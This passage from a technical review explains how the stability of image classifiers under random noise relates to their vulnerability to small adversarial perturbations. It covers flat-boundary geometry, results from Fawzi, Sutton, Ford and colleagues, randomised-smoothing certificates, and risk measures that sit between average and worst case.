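| 2 | 776 | 45.0% | 40.1% | 30.9% |

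At low noise levels, almost all label changes come from the pictures closest to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, no column can pass 50%, because half of all noise draws move the picture away from it. If a real picture's label changes more than half the time, its boundary can't be a single flat surface.

### Why the gap grows with the number of inputs

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) illustrate the cause with a small artificial task in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Each picture is a square grid of *n* pixels with one bright line, and the classifier has to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. Every pixel also has a small number *a* added to it if the line is vertical, or subtracted from it if the line is horizontal, so pictures with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels therefore labels every picture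 correctly without using the line's direction.

On a 5 by 5 pixel grid with a = 0.02, an attack changes the label of a vertical line by lowering all 25 pixels by 0.02. The changes have the same sign, so they lower the sum by 0.5, which is just enough to reach the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.02 changes the pixels by similar amounts, but the signs are mixed and most of the changes cancel. The sum typically moves by only √25 × 0.02 = 0.1. A move of at least 0.5 toward the boundary is five standard deviations, and its probability is about 3 in 10 million.

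In general, n changes of size a add up to na if they all push the same way, and to about √n × a if their signs are random. The ratio is √n. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this factor separates noise from attacks for every linear classifier. They define robustness to noise as the greatest length at which at most a share ε of random directions change the label. The formula above gives nearly the same length for large n. Noise of length L has σ = L/√n, so it changes the label with probability Φ(−m√n/L), which equals ε when

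$$L=\frac{m\sqrt n}{\lvert\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\rvert}.$$

When random noise has a probability ε = 1% of changing the label, its length L is 0.43√n times the length m of the smallest attack, where n is the number of input values. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values, so the noise must be 167 times as long as the smallest attack to reach that probability.

If the tester holds the noise level σ fixed, the flip probability stays at Φ(−m/σ) as the number of inputs n grows, because the noise gets longer but moves the input no further towards the boundary. If the tester instead holds the length of the noise fixed, the probability falls sharply as n grows. Noise ten times as long as m changes the label 16% of the time when n = 100, but only about once in 67 million draws when n = 3,072.

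A quadratic classifier is much harder to attack on the line-drawing task. It multiplies pairs of pixels, which lets it detect the line's direction, and Fawzi and colleagues show that on a small grid, the picture must change visibly before the label does. They conclude that adversarial robustness measures whether a classifier has learned a strong concept, such as orientation, or a weak one, such as a slight difference in brightness. Both classifiers could have a flip rate near zero in a test with modest noise.

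### Attacks with a limited choice of directions

Between random noise and a full attack lies an attacker who can combine only some directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, picked k directions at random and looked for the shortest label-changing alteration that mixes only those. If rₖ is that alteration and the boundary is flat, then with high probability

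$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\;m\ \le\ \lVert r_k\rVert_2\ \le\ \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\;m,$$

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on k and on how high the probability has to be, but not on n. With k = n this is an ordinary attack of length m. With k = 1 it is a single random direction, and the length is on the order of √n × m.

In the example that Fawzi and colleagues plot, ζ₁ and ζ₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when k is at least 250, so the length is within about 15% of √(n/k) × m. The length along a single direction is much less predictable. It is close to m√n/|z|, where z is a standard normal variable, and its median is 1.5√n × m. One direction in twenty reaches the boundary within 0.5√n × m, and another one in twenty needs more than 15√n × m.

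Because of the square root, an attacker who can combine a random 1% of the directions needs an alteration only ten times as long as the smallest attack, and that alteration may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrate this with alterations built only from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. There were 228 times as many inputs as directions, so the theorem suggests a length about 15 times that of the smallest attack. The hidden words changed the label, and the altered picture looks the same as the original.

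#### How flat is flat enough?

The theorem extends to curved boundaries if they bend gently. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of that ball at the place where it is smallest, so κ = 0 for a flat boundary. For two classes, their condition is

$$\kappa\ \le\ \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2\,m}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

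The radius has to be at least about 550 times m for a random 1% of the directions in a 224-by-224 photograph, and more than 750,000 times m for a single random direction.

The requirement is so strict because noise moves the picture a long way sideways. If the boundary curves around the picture with radius R, moving sideways by t brings the picture closer to the boundary by about t²/2R. In the earlier example, with m = 1 and σ = 0.25, t is about 97. Even with R = 10,000, the boundary comes closer by 97²/20,000 = 0.47, which leaves a distance of 0.53. The flip probability rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 1.7%. If the boundary curves away from the picture by the same amount, the probability instead falls to about 2 in a billion. This bend would be too slight to see in a plot of the boundary close to the picture, and it makes no practical difference to the smallest attack.

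Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 pictures for each of several networks. When the attack was limited to a hundredth of the directions, the average length needed to reach the boundary was 1.04 times the predicted one for VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, 1.05 times for LeNet on handwritten digits and 1.10 times for LeNet on CIFAR-10. They also plotted slices through the boundaries of three classifiers, which were nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes meet. These results support the formula for partly random attacks. They are weaker evidence for pure noise, because on a 224-by-224 colour picture it must be about 39 times as long as the partly random attack to reach the boundary, and the boundary's curvature can matter more over that distance.

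### Noise that favours some directions

The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, drop this assumption. They describe the noise by its covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance at each pixel and how the changes at different pixels vary together. If the total variance is 1, the factor between noise and attack becomes, up to a constant,

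$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2}{\lVert\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert_2},$$

where w is the list of weights of a linear classifier. For independent noise of equal strength at every pixel, this is √n. If all the noise lies along w, it is 1, and the advantage of noise over attack disappears.

The line-drawing classifier can also fail this way without an attacker. If a flickering lamp adds the same random amount to all 25 pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the changes all have the same sign, as in the attack. The label then changes with probability Φ(−1), or 16%, compared with 3 in 10 million under independent noise. A low flip rate under independent noise is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will be stable with a camera whose errors affect many pixels together.

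The gap can also nearly vanish in the L-infinity norm. If a classifier uses only one pixel, random noise that changes each pixel by up to b changes that pixel by nearly b, so an attack has hardly any advantage. For classifiers whose weights point in a typical random direction, the attack's advantage is again a factor on the order of √n.

Franceschi and colleagues tested noise that affects only nearly white pixels, using VGG-19 and 30,000 ImageNet pictures. They increased the noise until it changed the label in 15% of draws, then divided the noise's length by the estimated distance to the decision boundary. The ratio was mostly between ½√n and 2√n. The flat-boundary formula gives 0.96√n for this flip rate, so it is accurate to within a factor of about two for most pictures. The ratio could be even higher for pictures with many white pixels. White pixels are often background, and Franceschi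 and colleagues suggest that the position of these pixels is related to the directions in which the classifier is sensitive. This would violate the formula's assumption that the noise points in a typical direction.

The theory also predicts how coarsely a picture's pixel values can be rounded before the classifier changes its label, if the rounding errors are treated as random noise. As predicted, VGG-19 gave most pictures the same label when their pixel values were stored with only 3 bits each, which visibly distorts them.

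### Two definitions of stability

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give each property its own definition. A classifier f is ε-stable at a picture x if

$$f(x+s)=f(x)\quad\text{for every alteration } s \text{ with } \lVert s\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

It is ε-stable with confidence υ if

$$\mathbb{P}_{s\sim\mu}\big(f(x+s)=f(x)\big)\ge\upsilon,$$

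where μ is a stated probability distribution over alterations of length at most ε. The first property fails as soon as ε exceeds m. The second means that the picture's flip rate under μ is at most 1 − υ, so it can hold with a confidence close to 1 at lengths far greater than m.

Their first theorem puts a number on this. If the boundary is flat and s comes uniformly from a ball of radius r ≥ m around the picture, then

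$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+s)\ne f(x)\big)\ \le\ \frac12\left(1-\frac{m^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The chance that a random alteration crosses the nearby boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball, centred on the nearest boundary point and with a radius of √(r² − m²). The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, so the half-ball fills the share of the large ball given on the right. For r = 10m the two radii differ by only half a per cent, but with 3,072 inputs the half-ball fills only about one ten-millionth of the large ball.

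#### A model with data

The theorem concerns one picture that happens to lie near the boundary, but Sutton and colleagues also describe a model in which nearly all data lie near it. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier divides the space halfway between them. The classifier can be accurate even when ε is small and the balls overlap almost completely, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Most points are therefore on the correct side of the boundary, about ε away from it.

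Suppose ε = 0.05, n = 150,528 and the data are spread evenly. The classifier is then almost perfectly accurate, but an attack of length 0.1 works on nearly every point. A random alteration drawn from a ball of radius 2.5 causes an error with probability at most about 2 in 10 million.

In a second model, the classes are two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, so there is no gap between them. The distance from most points to the boundary then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which cancels the √n in Φ(−m√n/L). The probability that random alterations change the label therefore stays well above zero however large n becomes. A gap between the data and the boundary thus makes the smallest successful attack larger, but it also makes the remaining weakness harder to find with random tests.

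### Two thousand random alterations per picture

Sutton and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like this. For three of their datasets, they trained a separate small convolutional network to tell apart each pair of classes. The experiment then had three steps:

1. For each correctly classified picture, compute the gradient of the loss and find the shortest step in that direction that changes the label, trying 256 lengths from 0 to 5.
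2. Draw 2,000 random alterations from a ball and scale them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of that attack.
3. Count the picture as susceptible to noise if any of the 2,000 changes its label.

The ImageNet experiments used two ready-made networks with 1,000 labels, and only the tenfold scale is reported. The table gives the results on test pictures. For the first three datasets, these are medians over several pairs of classes. The last three columns show the share of pictures for which the attack worked.

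| Dataset | Picture size | Accuracy | Attack works | Noise, 2 times attack | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28, grey | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 30 × 30, colour | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 224 × 224, colour | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
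| ImageNet, VGG19 | 224 × 224, colour | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

These shares are higher than ordinary flip rates because an image counts if even one of its 2,000 draws changes the label. Sutton and colleagues show a cat image whose label changed in 83 of 2,000 draws of noise at ten times the attack's length, a flip rate of 4.2%. The label of an aeroplane image changed in 4 draws, or 0.2%. The noise on the cat image changed some pixel values by more than the full range from dark to bright, while the attack changed none by more than 0.19.

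Random noise two or five times as long as the attack misses most weaknesses, even with 2,000 tries per picture. Weaknesses are also harder to find with noise on ImageNet's larger pictures than on the small ones, as the theory predicts, although the ImageNet networks also differ from the others in size, training and number of labels.

### How well the flat model fits

The theorem's exact numbers fit the measurements much less well. With 3,072 inputs and noise up to ten times as long as m, the theorem allows at most one label change in about 10 million draws. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures should change label at least once in 2,000 draws, but about 2 in 5 did.

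Part of the explanation is that the attack's length is only an upper limit on m. The search tried only the direction of the gradient at the picture, which need not point to the nearest part of the boundary. In the bird-versus-cat task, 0.26% of the attackable test pictures changed their label under random alterations no longer than the attack, which proves that a shorter attack existed for those pictures.

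The probability falls so steeply that a small error in m changes it greatly. Suppose the true distance is two thirds of the attack's length. Noise ten times as long as the attack is then 15 times as long as m, and the chance of at least one label change in 2,000 draws is about 20%. If the true distance is half the attack's length, the chance is over 99%. An attack one and a half to two times longer than necessary would therefore be enough to explain the CIFAR-10 result.

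The same explanation is less convincing for ImageNet. With 150,528 inputs, the attack would have to be about 11 times longer than necessary before 2,000 draws had an even chance of changing the label. Only 1% to 3% of pictures changed label, and for some of them the attack may have been that much longer than necessary, but curvature is another likely cause. Having many labels also makes a change more likely. If a picture lies four standard deviations of the noise from each of 999 flat boundaries that face in unrelated directions, a draw has a 3 in 100,000 chance of crossing any given boundary but about a 3% chance of crossing at least one.

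Sutton and colleagues also prove a version of their result for uneven boundaries, but it limits how steeply the boundary can rise and fall relative to a flat surface. Flips decline exponentially only if that slope is less than roughly m divided by the length of the noise. For noise ten times as long as m, the slope has to stay below about one in ten. Nobody has shown that trained networks meet this condition.

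Another weakness of the two-ball model is that its bounds are useful only if a factor A, the greatest density of the data relative to an even spread over the ball, stays moderate as n grows. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If the data filled only 1/2ⁿ of the ball, A would be at least 2ⁿ and the bounds would be useless.

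The flat model therefore estimates the scale of the noise well but the probability of rare flips poorly. Franceschi and colleagues found that it predicts the noise needed for a 15% flip rate to within a factor of about two. But an error of that size in m can change the estimated flip probability from Φ(−4) to Φ(−2), or from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100. Sutton and colleagues infer that searching for attacks by sampling noise takes exponentially many draws. This holds for noise of fixed length near a flat boundary. It matters less for methods where the noise level can be chosen, such as randomised smoothing, because at a fixed σ the flip probability does not depend on n.

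### Close to the boundary but stable

With a single flat boundary and the same noise for every picture, the noise and the attack needed to change a prediction differ greatly in size, but the pictures rank in the same order of stability under both. The probability that noise changes the prediction, Φ(−m/σ), falls as the distance m to the boundary rises, so the picture nearest the boundary is always the least stable. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) explain why this order can change with other boundaries and kinds of noise. Some earlier work had proposed the distance to the nearest input that gets a different prediction as a general measure of robustness. Scher and Trügler object to using it to judge how well a prediction would survive accidental errors such as sensor noise.

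One of their cases has an exact solution. A classifier with two inputs returns label 1 only if x₁ is greater than a₁ and x₂ is greater than a₂, so its boundary has a right-angled corner. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from a point inside the corner to the two sides. The label survives independent Gaussian noise only if the point stays inside both, and the two probabilities multiply:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{label changes})=1-\Phi(d_1/\sigma)\,\Phi(d_2/\sigma).$$

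The smallest attack has length min(d₁, d₂) and does not depend on the other side at all. With σ = 1, three points compare as follows:

| Distances to the two sides | Smallest attack | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 29.2% |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.2 | 21.7% |

The first two points are equally easy to attack, but noise changes the second point's label almost twice as often. The third is harder to attack than the first, yet less stable under noise. This is possible because an attacker only has to reach the nearest part of the decision boundary, while noise can push a point across any part of it.

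Unequal noise can also make a point near the boundary more stable than one farther away, even where the boundary is flat. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one sensor and 1 in another. A point 0.5 from the boundary in the first sensor's direction almost never changes label, since the probability is Φ(−5). A point 0.8 away in the second sensor's direction changes label with probability Φ(−0.8), or 21%.

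Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on three trained classifiers. One identifies species of iris, one classifies radar signals from the ionosphere, and one uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport will be below 10 kilometres. For the first two, they assumed Gaussian errors of various sizes. The two measures gave partly different rankings of the predictions, and the strength of their correlation depended on the size of the errors. They had better information about the errors for the airport, because the weather data include ten alternative reconstructions of each hour's weather. From these they estimated how uncertain each variable was and how the errors varied together. Many of the airport predictions had a flip probability near zero, and none was above 50%, which is also the maximum possible with a flat boundary.

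They warn that their sampling method suits only data with few inputs, because random draws cannot explore a high-dimensional space. This is true of a search for the worst alteration but too pessimistic about estimating a flip rate, since the standard error of a measured share depends on the number of draws and not on the number of inputs, n. With 10,000 draws, a flip rate of 20% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points whether the input has ten values or 150,528. In high dimensions, describing the noise realistically is often harder than estimating the flip rate.

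## What a noise test can say about the nearest attack

If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance m from a picture, noise of level σ changes the picture's label with probability Φ(−m/σ). A tester can therefore measure how often noise changes the label, solve for m, and so estimate the length of the smallest attack without running one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that such estimates come close to measured attack distances for several networks. They argue that we should expect small adversarial alterations to exist for a classifier that makes errors in noise.

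### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues describe both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which contains every input that the classifier labels wrongly. A noise test measures how often a noisy copy of a picture falls inside this set, while an attack looks for the point of the set nearest to the picture. Let μ be the probability that noise of level σ causes an error on a given picture. If the error set lies behind a flat boundary, its distance from the picture is

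$$m=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1% this value is −2.33, so an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23.

The formula applies to individual pictures. If every picture in a dataset has an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.25, the boundary is about 0.58 from each of them. But the average would also be about 1% if a tenth of the pictures had an error rate of 10% and noise hardly ever affected the rest. The boundary would then be about 0.32 from each picture in that tenth.

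To check the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of a picture's noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained on ordinary or noisy pictures, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They plotted medians over groups of 50 pictures, and most groups lay close to the line m = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network departed from the line the most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the comparison does not cover larger distances.

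Individual pictures can depart much further from the prediction. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which implies a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region. An attack aimed at that label reached it at 0.189, so the estimate was reasonable. But an attack that could end at any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance.

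### A bound for error sets of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise causes an error with probability μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance is largest when the boundary is flat, where it equals this limit. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and found that the median distance to an error was close to the limit for all five networks they tested. Errors could therefore be much farther from the noisy pictures only if the networks made fewer errors in noise.

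The theorem limits the distance to the error set from noisy copies, but not from the clean picture. Suppose a classifier with 3,072 inputs is right about everything within 5.71 of a picture and wrong about everything beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length close to 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 in about 1% of draws. The typical noisy copy is then only 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean picture is 5.71 away. A thin spike of errors can also reach almost to the clean picture and occupy so little space that noise practically never lands in it. −σΦ⁻¹(μ) can therefore be too small or too large as an estimate of the clean picture's distance from the nearest error.

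### When no label changes

Suppose a tester draws 2,000 noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.25 and none changes the label. The true flip rate could still be 0.15%, because at that rate 2,000 draws contain no change about one time in twenty. Even if the boundary is flat, the test supports only the conclusion that m is at least 0.74. More draws raise this figure very slowly:

| Draws, all with the same label | 95% upper limit on the flip rate | Smallest m consistent with it, flat boundary |
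|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.00 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 1.25 |

The flip rate would have to be about 2 × 10⁻³³ to support a distance of 3, and no tester could make the roughly 10³³ draws needed to confirm it. Even an alteration of length 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour photograph, changes each value by only about two steps on an 8-bit scale.

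Ford and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Sutton and colleagues' attacks on noise-stable classifiers. A short attack probably exists if noise often changes a picture's label, but the boundary may still be well within an attacker's reach even when noise never changes the label in a test of ordinary size.

Stronger noise makes the test more informative if the classifier's labels still don't change. At σ = 1, the same 2,000 unchanged labels would support a distance of 2.97. But networks make many errors in much weaker noise, even after training on it. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test pictures had an error rate of at least one in 1,000, which corresponds to a distance of at most 0.31.

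### Using noise to check a defence

Ford and colleagues ran noise tests on published defences against attacks, including JPEG compression, coarser pixel values and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences did not improve adversarial robustness. The defences made the gradients vanish, so standard attacks could not find the remaining errors. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either, so a noise test would have given an early warning, and it takes much less work than a thorough search for attacks. Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence also report results on corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C, and that readers distrust a defence that helps only against small attacks.

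The noise test can raise a false alarm. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L-infinity changes, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, no change below 0.3 can make a black pixel count as white, but noise with σ = 0.3 does this to about 5% of black pixels. A defence that fails the noise test needs closer examination, but it may still be useful.

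### Randomised smoothing

An estimate of the nearest attack becomes a guarantee if the classifier itself takes a majority vote under noise. This method is called randomised smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. From any base classifier f they construct a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of the picture:

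$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\sigma z)=c\big),$$

where z is a list of independent standard normal values. If f gives the winning label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives that label to every picture within an L2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

To see why, consider an attacker who adds δ to the picture. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Before the move, at most a share 1 − p of the cloud received other labels. The move raises this share most if those labels all lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that case the winning label's share falls to

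$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. Any other arrangement leaves the winning label with at least this share. With μ = 1 − p, the formula for R is the same as Ford and colleagues' formula for m. They used a flat boundary as an approximation to the real one. Here it is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any f.

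#### Certifying one picture

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Compute a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

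Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat". The lower limit for p is about 98.9%, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. No alteration shorter than this can change g's label unless the sampling has overstated p, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Even if all 100,000 copies had been labelled "cat", the radius would have been only 0.95. A radius of 1 would require about 220,000 copies, all labelled "cat".

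The guarantee doesn't cover f. If a thin spike of f's errors reaches within 0.01 of the cat picture, an attacker who can query f directly can fool it with an alteration of only about 0.01. Hardly any noisy copies land in the spike, so p and the radius for g barely change. The certificate applies only if the user classifies by majority vote, which takes many runs of the network for every picture. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 runs per picture, and on 1% with 10,000 runs.

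The base classifier also has to classify very noisy pictures correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on pictures with added noise. The table gives some of their ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which g returns the right label with a radius at least as large as the one shown.

| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Share of noisy copies that f must label correctly | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of g on unaltered pictures |
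|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.87% | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy is also a measure of stability, since it counts the pictures whose error rate in noise is below a set value. Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. Larger pictures partly offset this loss because their neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. For example, averaging a 224-by-224 picture in 4-by-4 blocks reduces it to 56 by 56 and divides the noise level by four.

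#### Recent certificates

Later methods run the noisy picture through a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy pictures into clean ones, before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested this on ImageNet at noise levels from 1 to 2, using a ready-made classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Taking a vote over five denoised versions rather than one increased certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The vote makes the label of an easy picture more consistent, which raises p and therefore the radius.

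The diffusion model may misestimate the noise at large radii and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to be robust to these errors. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at an L2 radius of 1.25.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains. Its method calculates the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes and is never smaller than the L2 norm, so an L1 radius of 3 covers fewer alterations than an L2 radius of 3. The result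 also calls for caution because the method relies on an approximation, whereas Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds without any assumption about how the network behaves between samples.

#### Certificates for image transformations

Smoothing also works with random transformations in place of noise. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, applied it to gamma correction, which changes the brightness of a picture by raising every pixel value to a power γ. At γ = 1 the picture stays the same, and at γ = 2 a value of 0.5 becomes 0.25. They draw γ at random from a Rayleigh distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, scaled so that half the draws are below 1. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, it is safe for every γ between

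$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln 0.5}}.$$

For p = 90%, a random test of one brightness parameter, γ, protects the smoothed classifier against an adversary who chooses any value of γ from 0.39 to 1.82.

The proof requires that two transformations in a row equal a single transformation of the same kind. Gamma correction meets this requirement in theory, since raising a value to the power 2 and then 3 is the same as raising it to the power 6. But rounding to 8 bits after each step breaks this property, and so does interpolation when the scale changes. Muravev and Petiushko compensated for the rounding with a second layer of smoothing that used Gaussian noise, and certified accuracy dropped considerably.

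They also tested many values of γ directly. The smoothed classifier withstood about the same range of γ as its base classifier, which they had trained on random gamma corrections. For this transformation, smoothing made it possible to prove robustness but hardly increased it.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Sometimes a tester wants rare failures to count for more than they do in an average, without letting one improbable alteration decide the result. Several measures can weight failures this way.

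Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, define the statistically robust risk as the loss averaged over both pictures and random alterations:

$$r_{\text{stat}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\text{loss}(f(x'),y)\big],$$

where x′ is an altered version of x. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this is the error rate under random alterations. Other losses can count some errors more heavily, such as a car's failure to detect a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues support the measure with an example from medical imaging. A network may withstand every attack on 80% of scans but often fail in ordinary noise on the other 20%. Patients may be better off with a network that is right for 95% of random alterations overall, even if attacks succeed on more of the scans.

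Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, give high losses more weight by raising them to a power q:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\text{loss}(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, the highest losses dominate, and the value approaches the worst case.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* instead ignores a chosen share ρ of the alterations and takes the highest loss among the rest. This quantity is hard to minimise, so the paper's training method minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ, known as the conditional value at risk.

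To compare the measures, suppose a picture has ten equally likely alterations and two possible labels. The loss is −ln of the probability the classifier assigns to the true label, so a loss above 0.69 means an error. Classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on nine alterations and 3.0 on the tenth. Classifier B has a loss of 0.5 on all ten.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically robust risk, average loss | 0.39 | 0.50 | A |
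| Statistically robust risk, share of errors | 10% | 0% | B |
| Rice and colleagues' norm, q = 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | B |
| Rice and colleagues' norm, q = 10 | 2.38 | 0.50 | B |
| Highest loss after ignoring 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |
| Highest loss after ignoring 5% | 3.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Average over the worst 10% | 3.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Worst case | 3.00 | 0.50 | B |

A does better if the average loss matters or if one failure in ten is acceptable. The measure that ignores the worst 10% and the measure that averages over it give opposite rankings, although *Probabilistically Robust Learning* uses the averaging measure as a substitute for the other during training.

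If A's bad alteration instead has a probability of one in a million, A's average loss and its norm with q = 2 both fall to about 0.10, so A does better than B on both measures. With q = 10, A's norm is still 0.75 and B does better, but a tester who draws 500 random alterations will almost certainly miss the bad one and report 0.10. Rice and colleagues therefore use a sampling method that moves towards alterations with high losses. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and q = 1,000, this method gave an estimate of 4.99, while 500 plain random draws gave 1.22. The higher estimate is better because plain sampling misses the highest losses.

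The ranking of two real networks changes in the same way. Rice and colleagues drew alterations within an L-infinity limit of 0.03 and obtained these average values:

| CIFAR-10 network | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The ordinary network has the lower loss under random alterations, but the adversarially trained one is already ahead at q = 10.

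*Probabilistically Robust Learning* counts an image as a success if the classifier correctly labels at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its randomly altered copies. The table shows the paper's CIFAR-10 results for ρ = 1%, with alterations of up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. The last column gives accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack within the same limit.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Pictures with at least 99% of alterations correct | Accuracy under attack |
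|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

The probabilistically robust network does best when the test ignores one alteration in a hundred, yet it has almost no resistance to the attack. Geometry helps explain why a tolerance of only 1% matters so much. If a picture has 3,072 values, the boundary is flat and the random alterations have L2 length up to 1, a distance of 0.042 from the boundary is enough to withstand 99% of the alterations. A distance of 0.086 is enough for all but one in a million, but withstanding every alteration requires a distance of 1.

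## How adversarially trained classifiers behave under simulated corruptions

The effect of adversarial training on prediction stability depends on the corruption. It often makes predictions more stable under noise and some kinds of blur, but some adversarially trained networks change more predictions under simulated fog than an ordinary network does, even though they resist small adversarial perturbations. A network whose predictions are stable under random noise can also still fail under attack.

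### What a small limit leaves out

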